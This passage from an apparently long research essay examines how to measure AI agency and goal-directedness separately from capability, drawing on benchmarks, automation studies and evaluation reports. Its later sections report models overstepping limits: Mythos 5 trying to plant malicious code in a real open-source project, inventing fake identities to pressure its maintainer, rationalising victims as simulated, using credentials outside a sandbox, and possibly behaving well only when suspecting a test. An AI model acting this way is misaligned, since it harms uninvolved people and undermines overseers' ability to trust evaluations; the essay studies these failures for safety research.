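The Code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. It also splits autonomy between these two lists.

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, accepts it as an adequate way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Despite its three lists, the Code gives capability priority. Under Appendix 1.2, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The appendix also lists a model's capabilities and reach as factors that may increase a systemic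 risk, but does not list how persistently the model pursues goals. The experts who led the drafting explain, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. An office agent built on a much weaker model would normally fall outside these rules, whatever its owner connected it to.

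A developer whose new model falls under the rules can skip evaluation by outside experts if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and it must also have no known difference in propensities or affordances that would materially increase the risk. The drafters evidently thought that two models with the same scores could pose different risks.

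### Ability that a model leaves unused

Inspectors can use a company's records to check directness of impact, and capability tests such as METR's time horizon cover long-term planning. Goal-directedness is harder to measure, because most tests don't separate how hard a system tries from how capable it is.

A navigation metric in Lassiter and Bent's survey shows the problem. An agent that reaches its destination scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took. A robot that walks 20 metres to a couch 10 metres away scores one half. It would get the same score whether it misjudged the layout of the house or wandered off to look at something else.

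Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

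Here $R$ is the return, or total reward for a task, and $E$ is its average over many attempts. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's own return, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the best possible return for a system with the same relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of those capabilities, 0 means it does only as well as chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the model can do.

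Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random play produces towers of 14 cm on average. A strong model could reach 18 cm but reaches only 16. Its score is

$$\frac{16 - 14}{18 - 14} = 0.5$$

A weak model is bad at judging which blocks are tall, so the best it could do is 15.5 cm, and it reaches 15.5. Its score is

$$\frac{15.5 - 14}{15.5 - 14} = 1$$

The strong model builds the taller tower but is the less goal-directed of the two. If real models behave like this, goal-directedness differs from performance.

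This idea is narrower than Chan and colleagues' because it covers only a goal that someone has just given the model. A model quietly pursuing a different goal could score low on this test.

A high score is also neither good nor bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for using unethical means to reach a long-term goal, and that many ethical principles require people to show restraint in pursuing their goals. For example, it is wrong to commit fraud even for an acceptable goal such as making money.

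### Towers and noisy rulers

The experiment used a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but every reading contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. There were four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
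- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, work out how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Plan and Execute: solve the same problem and then build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Finding $R_{\text{full}}$ is difficult because nobody can directly observe what a model would do if it tried its hardest. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by breaking each task into smaller ones and testing the model on each one separately. In one subtask, the model had to estimate the height of a single block. In others, it had to list possible ways of dividing the blocks, work out the heights for a given division, pick the best division, or build towers specified for it.

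They then combined the results in a simulation. For Information Gathering, the simulation takes the true block heights from a real attempt and adds to each an error drawn from those the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. It picks the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the model's ceiling. Stacking two blocks at random gives the baseline.

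Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. Each model attempted every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds (different random starting points) for each number of blocks. They also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but these often made up the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them.

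### What the models did

No model was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were small enough that chance could explain them.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built poor towers. An office agent might similarly check an account number in three places when that is its only task, but only once when it has forty invoices to pay.

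The best evidence that goal-directedness differs from capability comes from the Plan and Execute task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness scores were low. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't do the task perfectly either, but they did nearly as well as their capabilities allowed and scored very high. Across the eight models, Everitt and colleagues found no strong relationship between capability and goal-directedness.

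The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which would be surprising if the measure were mostly noise. Two other tests gave a similar order, with some exceptions. One tested whether a model would rebuild a tower that fell down once it reached a certain height, and the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern there. The other counted how many measurements a model took when estimating a height.

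Encouragement increased goal-directedness, but only somewhat. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at Information Gathering when urged to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it stayed far below its estimated ceiling. So whoever writes the instructions can partly control this propensity, though most of it seems to come from the model.

### Effort or skill?

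A defender of the capability view can object that combining steps is also a skill. On this view, a model that can do every step but not the whole task has reached the limit of what it can do, and is not holding anything back.

Everitt and colleagues reply that, in their logs, models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach a task, although all of them needed a nudge to realise that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best. To test whether models do worse as a conversation gets longer, they walked the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once. A lack of skill also doesn't easily explain why models took too few measurements, since to take another they only had to repeat a command they had just used.

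However, a similar gap appears on problems so short that lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested models on problems with two or more steps and measured how often a model failed the whole problem despite being able to solve each step. For a small version of Meta's Llama 3, this rate was between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. Some of what Everitt and colleagues call a lack of goal-directedness could therefore be a weakness in combining steps.

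The same study gives a reason to expect that goal-directedness will be harder to measure apart from capability in newer models. Size alone did not close the gap, which was no smaller in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the 70-billion one. But the gap was 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49% for a model without reasoning training, and it fell from 41% to 31% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. If a similar improvement carried over to the block tasks, more models would score close to 1. $R_{\text{actual}}$ would then nearly equal $R_{\text{full}}$, so we could predict a model's performance from its capabilities. And if every model had the same score, the score couldn't help predict which one would do harm.

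This is an inference from a different kind of test. Everitt and colleagues' results cover models from early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which are the most likely to have changed. Even if every model eventually scored 1, that would only mean they all use their full ability on the goal they are given. They could still differ in what they do to reach that goal, and in what they do when nobody has given them one.

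### How far to trust the ceiling

The goal-directedness score is accurate only if the estimate of what a model could do is accurate. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If it holds back on both, the estimate will be too low and the score too high. Suppose the strong model in the earlier example could really have reached 20 cm, but held back on the subtasks too. Its true score would be 2 divided by 6, or about 0.33, instead of 0.5.

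The measure is also least reliable for very weak models. If a model's ceiling is only 14.5 cm, the whole range between random play and full effort is half a centimetre, so an error of 0.2 cm in measuring its performance would shift its score by 0.4. The same error would shift the strong model's score by only 0.05. This makes it harder to compare weak models with strong ones, which is the obvious way to test whether goal-directedness varies independently of capability.

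The experiment also used only one toy world. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before anyone treats goal-directedness as an established trait with predictive power. The method also needs tasks that divide neatly into parts, and much office work can't be divided that way. For example, paying suppliers on time involves reading invoices and using the bank's software, which are easy to test separately, but also knowing when to phone someone, which is harder to test separately.

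### Other ways to separate them

Researchers have since tried other approaches, such as scoring what an agent sets out to do separately from what it manages to do. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-using agents for "blind" goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether doing so is feasible, safe or reliable. For example, an agent might decide to submit somebody's private data, and then either succeed or fail to navigate the menus.

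| Model | Showed blind goal-directedness | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |

The two small models were the most inclined to press on and the least able to follow through. *Just Do It!?* attributes their low completion rates to limited capability rather than better alignment, though they would look the safest of the three to anyone who read only the right-hand column. The table includes only three models from a larger group, and the small ones are especially clear examples, so it does not show that inclination generally falls as capability rises. It does show that evaluators can measure inclination and capability separately, and that the two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

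*Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how far strategic factors in a model's situation explain its behaviour, and tested across many models whether they explain more in more capable ones. The main analysis sorted models into four groups using METR's time horizons, and a further check used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Neither showed a strong trend. This counts against the idea that this propensity simply follows from capability, though a clear difference between equally capable models would be stronger evidence.

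Propensities also need a different kind of scale. In the standard statistical model of a test, a person or machine with more ability is always more likely to succeed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) replaces this with a model in which there can be too much of a trait as well as too little. The probability of success becomes

$$P = \sigma\big(a_l(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a_u(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

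where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the useful range, $a_l$ and $a_u$ set how sharply success falls off at each limit, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The office agent's willingness to go ahead without asking can be placed on a scale from −3 to 3. If the useful range for paying invoices is from −1 to 1 and both values of $a$ are 2, an agent at 0 succeeds about 78% of the time, while an agent at 3, which never asks about anything, succeeds about 2% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second part of the formula becomes 1, which leaves the ordinary capability model. Capability is therefore the special case in which more is never worse. This is another reason to keep propensities out of a score that treats agency as a single scale from less to more.

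### Looking inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to measure goal-directedness. An agent that keeps failing may lack ability rather than motivation, and an agent with the wrong goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a target square one step at a time. They then used probes, small programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activity, to find where the model represented itself and the target on the grid.

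Examining a model's internal representations offers a different way to allow for limited ability. If a model moves left because it represents the target as being on the left, the move is goal-directed even when the target is on the right. Arghal and colleagues found that the model held a rough map of the grid and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Before the model reasoned about a move, its internal activity contained more information about the layout and the steps ahead, and afterwards it was more focused on the next move.

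Some of the tests relied only on behaviour. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as expected from limited ability. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the picture. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was no longer needed, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

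The model's response to the useless key is a small example of behavior that neither a capability score nor Everitt and colleagues' formula would describe well. The model reached the target in almost 99% of attempts, and yet it was also drawn to an object that merely looked like a goal. However, Arghal and colleagues studied one model in a very simple world. They avoided grids that the model could see only in part, because even the most advanced models did so badly there that it was difficult to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

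### Whose goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They mainly criticise an earlier definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a particular goal. In one example, they replace a mouse looking for cheese in a maze with a stone. The stone can't move, so its behaviour would be the same whether or not it was trying to reach the cheese.

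They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle such cases, because it first measures what a system can do. For the stone, $R_{\text{full}}$ equals $R_{\text{random}}$, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score, which seems the right result.

Their other objections are harder to answer. One is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win quickly. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, the model that scored 0.5 may have been aiming to build a fairly tall tower with little effort, and achieved this perfectly. Its score would then be low only relative to the goal that the researchers chose.

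Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real agents respond to each other. If a second mouse sees the first walking away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Calculating the best possible behaviour quickly becomes impractical in such situations. An office agent that delays a payment might be negotiating or might have forgotten, and nobody can say how close it came to the best possible behaviour without predicting how the supplier would have reacted.

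These objections limit what a score can mean, but they don't make it arbitrary. Two laboratories that agree on a task and a goal can run the same test and should get similar results, though they can't claim to have found the goal that a model "really" has. The measure is therefore most useful when a company has given its agent a clear instruction, and least useful for detecting goals that nobody intended.

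### Profiles and what they leave out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents with a profile in place of a single score. It has four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. It depends both on how much an agent can change there and on how much the environment matters to people.
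- Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue, for example by breaking it into smaller goals and balancing them.
- Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well.

They apply the scheme to four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car and a version of Claude that can use tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
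|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs have a clear order. Claude is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and the Waymo car is higher than AlphaGo on all four. The car cannot be ranked against Claude, because it is more autonomous but less general. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but its profile is low and it can affect nothing outside the game.

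However, the profile does not separate agency from capability. Generality is how many things a system can do well. Goal complexity is mostly how complex a goal a system can handle, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring it partly by how long the same tasks take people, as METR does. Efficacy combines a system's abilities with its surroundings. Autonomy comes closest to being separate from capability, but even its levels describe what a system "can" do without help.

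The profile also has no dimension for how persistently an agent pursues a goal or how much of its ability it applies. If the strong and weak tower builders differed at all in goal complexity, the difference would be in the wrong direction. The profile would need an extra entry for propensity, and Everitt and colleagues' score is one candidate.

The efficacy scale also has a gap. It distinguishes three kinds of environment: simulated, "mediated" (where an agent affects the world only through people) and physical (where it handles material objects). The chat assistant in the accounts office works in a mediated environment. The office agent sends money without a person in between but never handles a material object, so it fits none of the three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize that such systems matter, since one of their examples is an AI that carries out market transactions worth millions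 of dollars. They describe their levels as a first guide that needs refinement.

They also recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, since the profile of a single model "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment.

### One score or several?

A single agency score could still be useful if its parts usually rose and fell together, just as a general fitness score can be useful even though strength and stamina are different things. Everitt and colleagues found some consistency of this kind, but only between different tests of goal-directedness. No comparable finding links goal-directedness to directness of impact. There is little reason to expect a link within a single model, since training largely determines how goal-directed the model is, while the customer chooses how direct its impact is.

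A rough overall judgement is good enough for some purposes, such as deciding which products belong in a database of agents. For predicting harm, the parts are more informative, and separating them also answers the worry about counting the same abilities twice. Evaluators can include planning, and skill at working from vague instructions, in their measure of capability $C$. With $G$ for goal-directedness and $D$ for directness of impact, the prediction test becomes

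$$P(H \mid C, G, D) \neq P(H \mid C)$$

Either $G$ or $D$ alone could make the difference. Researchers can also vary $D$ much more cleanly than $G$, by giving the same model write access in one trial and withholding it in the next. Changing $G$ usually means changing the instructions or retraining the model, and retraining may also alter its capabilities.

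## Does more agency bring more harm when capability is held fixed?

Mitchell and colleagues argued that risk rises with autonomy but did not measure the relationship. To do so, researchers would have to vary a system's agency, hold its capability fixed and measure the harm. The available evidence comes from experiments on automation, tests of language models and records of agents in use, and each covers only part of that comparison.

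### The ideal test

The accounts office would be a good place to run the test. The company could use a weak model and a strong one, each as both a chat assistant and an office agent. It would assign invoices to the four arrangements at random, so that none gets easier work, and count mistaken payments and other harms by the same rules in all four. Comparing one model's results across the two jobs would show the effect of agency, and comparing the two models in the same job would show the effect of the model.

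Here are some invented results, in harms per 1,000 tasks:

| | Chat assistant (low agency) | Office agent (high agency) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 | 4 |
| Strong model | 2 | 16 |

Agency has incremental validity in this example because someone who knew only that the company was using the strong model could not tell whether to expect 2 harms or 16.

The table also shows that the two factors interact. Starting from the weak chat assistant, a stronger model alone adds 1 harm and more agency alone adds 3. If the effects added up, the strong office agent would cause 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 harms. If they multiplied, it would cause 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, because the stronger model doubles the harm and the office job quadruples it. It actually causes 16, so the combination does something that neither factor does alone. For example, the strong office agent might get around a payment limit by a method that the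 weak model could not find and the chat assistant would have no chance to use.

Statisticians usually write this as

$$\log \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 CA$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of harm, and $C$ and $A$ are 0 when capability and agency are low and 1 when they are high. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the effects multiply. In the example $e^{\beta_3} = 16/8 = 2$, so an analyst who left out the last term and multiplied the separate effects would expect half the harm that the strong office agent really causes.

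The rows of the table do not isolate capability, because the two models may also differ in what they tend to do. The two jobs differ in access and approval. A third job, in which the agent can reach the bank but a clerk has to confirm each payment, would separate the effects of access and approval.

The test would also have to be large. The company would need about 4,300 tasks in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1 and 4 harms per 1,000 tasks, at the usual 5% significance level. For a disaster that might happen once in ten million tasks, such a trial is not feasible. Researchers therefore mostly study milder or simulated harms and have to judge how well the results apply to real disasters.

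### What happens to people when machines do more

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ran experiments of this kind long before language models. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of a job the machine does. At a low degree, a machine might only collect or analyse information, while at a higher degree it recommends an action or carries one out.

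A higher degree of automation clearly improved performance when the automation worked and, less consistently, reduced people's workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse and understood less of what was going on. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the accounts office, this would be the step from software that highlights unusual invoices to software that decides which invoices to pay.

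More agency can therefore reduce harm on ordinary days and increase it on bad ones, and the net effect depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose the highlighting software leaves 2 harms per 1,000 tasks when it works and 100 when it fails, and the deciding software leaves 1 and 300. If $f$ is the share of tasks on which the software fails, the deciding software does more harm overall when

$$300f + (1 - f) > 100f + 2(1 - f)$$

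which means when $f$ is above 1/201, or about one failure in 200 tasks. Below that, the more agentic system is the safer one. These numbers are made up. Onnasch and colleagues summarised the effects by statistical significance, which does not give a figure for the extra harm at each step.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off in a realistic setting, with trained operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find it. Operators with years of training may keep track of the plant whatever the machine is doing, or the experiment may have missed the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that it had no measure of routine performance and might have had too little statistical power. It is therefore unclear whether the laboratory results apply to experts. The simulator result is less reassuring for a company that gives its office agent to a new clerk, who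 lacks the operators' training.

These experiments come close to changing agency while holding capability fixed, but they test only a limited kind of agency. The harm arises because people lose track of a process they no longer carry out themselves. The machines mostly followed rules their designers had given them and did not search for ways around obstacles. The results are therefore evidence about directness of impact, but they provide little evidence about goal-directedness.

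### The same model answering and acting

Researchers can keep a language model the same and change only what it is doing. Early studies concentrated on malicious users. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave models tools and 110 harmful tasks, and found that leading models often complied without being tricked. It mainly measured models that were acting, so it provides little evidence about what acting adds. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two settings directly, and found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat often attempted them when operating a web browser.

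A more puzzling case is the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 in July 2026, in which no user had asked for anything malicious. Anthropic describes a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, in the most serious run Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated open-source project. It also created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. A human reviewer caught the attempt, and the institute has found no resulting harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

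Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode without internet access to find out whether the model had made an honest mistake. When the record of a task grows too long for a model to process at once, the model continues from a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, or let it continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator supplied realistic responses.

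After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Other models also showed this gap. Six of the seven models, all except Opus 5.5, attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

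When questioned, Mythos 5 recognised that the maintainer was real, so an evaluator who tested its judgement only in conversation would have expected it to stop. This is good evidence that its answers are a poor guide to its actions. It is not quite a comparison of harm at two levels of agency, because a model that is answering a question has no opportunity to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks, so such a weakness would matter outside testing too.

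Another result comes closer to showing an effect of agency itself. Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked on the task, although the evidence did not support this. If this also happens in other work, then pursuing a goal over many steps can produce a false belief that the model would not have held at the start, and agency would do more than amplify existing faults. However, a longer task also gives a model more material to misread, and the replays cannot fully separate this from the effect of pursuing the goal.

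In the runs where a model attacked, it had explicitly considered the harm in its written reasoning between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every reason that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the work to continue.

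Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is to complete the task. The evidence for a motive is indirect because it relies on the models' own account of their reasoning. But Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation.

### Different models with the same access

The other half of the ideal test is to hold agency fixed and change the model. The July incident came close to this by accident, because UK AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, all with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking turned off.

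| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models had the access that made the actions possible, so access does not explain the difference in their rates.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The institute used two versions of the exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. Very hard tasks may make models more likely to do this, although Mythos 5 sometimes did so even with the instructions it needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs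 are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be.

Järviniemi and colleagues followed up with a larger and better controlled comparison. They wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the reasons models gave when they did not try.

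| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

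Hacking skill cannot explain why the rate of attacks fell from 60% to almost nothing across the three models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card. If the rate of attacks depended only on skill and access, it should have stayed level or risen from one model to the next.

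Capability still matters. Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, and GPT-5.5 mostly because of practical obstacles. Greater skill or an easier target would remove GPT-5.5's reason but not Opus 5.5's. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each newer and more capable one, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability might partly explain this. The invented two-by-two table shows this sort of interaction, with skill making much more difference once a model has both the access and the inclination to use it.

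A model may be unlikely to attack strangers on its own initiative and still be too willing to help a person who wants to. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these exercises, but in Anthropic's tests of agents it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. A single score for propensity would hide this difference, so it would have the same problem as a single score for agency.

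### A lower rate, or a better guess about the test?

Anthropic's sandbox tests point in the same direction. A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate a system from everything outside it, and Anthropic deliberately weakened it for these tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

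METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. So the rate fell to less than a twelfth of its earlier level while capability rose. On its face, this is strong evidence that developers can change what a model tends to do without making it less capable.

The difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model might behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. Let $s$ be the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test, $a_1$ the rate of bad behaviour when it does and $a_0$ the rate when it does not. Evaluators then observe

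$$a = s\,a_1 + (1 - s)\,a_0$$

Suppose Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise left it in 39% of scenarios, the same rate as Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, its overall rate would fall to 3.1% with no improvement in the cases that resemble real use. This calculation shows only how much suspicion would be needed to produce that rate. The real explanation may well be a mixture of better inclinations and better guessing about when it is being tested.

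The same doubt applies to the 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its behaviour rather than skill, in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's more recent models raised it much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. They have a similar worry about Opus 5.5 in the replays, where suspicion of a test generally led models not to attack.

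Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool responses were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it had concluded that nobody would be hurt, in which case its attack rate on the real internet might be lower than 32%. For this reason, the researchers left it out of the replays. They still count its attacks as a failure because the attacks were outside the task whether or not the victims existed.

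The possibility that the models detected the test is a weaker objection to the claim that capability scores are not enough. The later Claude models may have better inclinations or may just be better at spotting a test, but no one could have learned either from their hacking scores. The possibility does complicate the distinction between capability and propensity, because spotting a test is also a capability.

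### Agents in everyday use

Laboratory tests are deliberately extreme, so they may not show what happens when ordinary customers give agents more freedom. The largest set of figures on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from software that customers had built on Claude. Claude then rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working.

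Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. One that did involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, which scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were tests. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

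These figures don't measure harm, because the risk score only estimates how much damage an action could do if it went wrong, and Anthropic had no record of whether it did. Anthropic also couldn't see all of its customers' systems, so a person may have reviewed some of the work later. The figures are better evidence of where people allow autonomy, which seems to be mostly where a mistake would do little damage.

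That pattern of caution could hide a real effect of agency. Suppose the accounts office handles two sorts of payment, and its harms per 1,000 payments are as follows:

| | Clerk approves each payment | Agent pays without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Regular suppliers | 1 | 4 |
| New suppliers | 10 | 40 |

Removing the clerk's approval makes either sort of payment four times as harmful. But a careful company would let the agent work alone mostly on payments to regular suppliers. If such payments make up 95% of those made without approval and 40% of those made with it, the overall harm rate is 5.8 without approval and 6.4 with it. Anyone who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the agent was slightly safer on its own.

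Task difficulty can distort the records in the opposite direction. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job. If complex tasks also go wrong more often, agents working without a human will have a worse record even if human involvement makes no difference.

The amount of work also matters. An office agent that runs all night may process ten times as many invoices as a clerk with a chat assistant, so at the same error rate it could make ten times as many mistaken payments. Whether to attribute the extra mistakes to agency depends on whether the concern is the company's total losses or how often the agent gets a payment wrong.

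Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent had more freedom and did better, but the models and the product had also improved, and people probably intervene less because an agent is doing well. The figures therefore don't show how the same agent would have done with fewer interventions.

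Anthropic also sells the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Comparing their incidents would hold capability fixed, but the customers differ, so if Mythos had fewer incidents, the vetting might be the reason.

### What incident databases leave out

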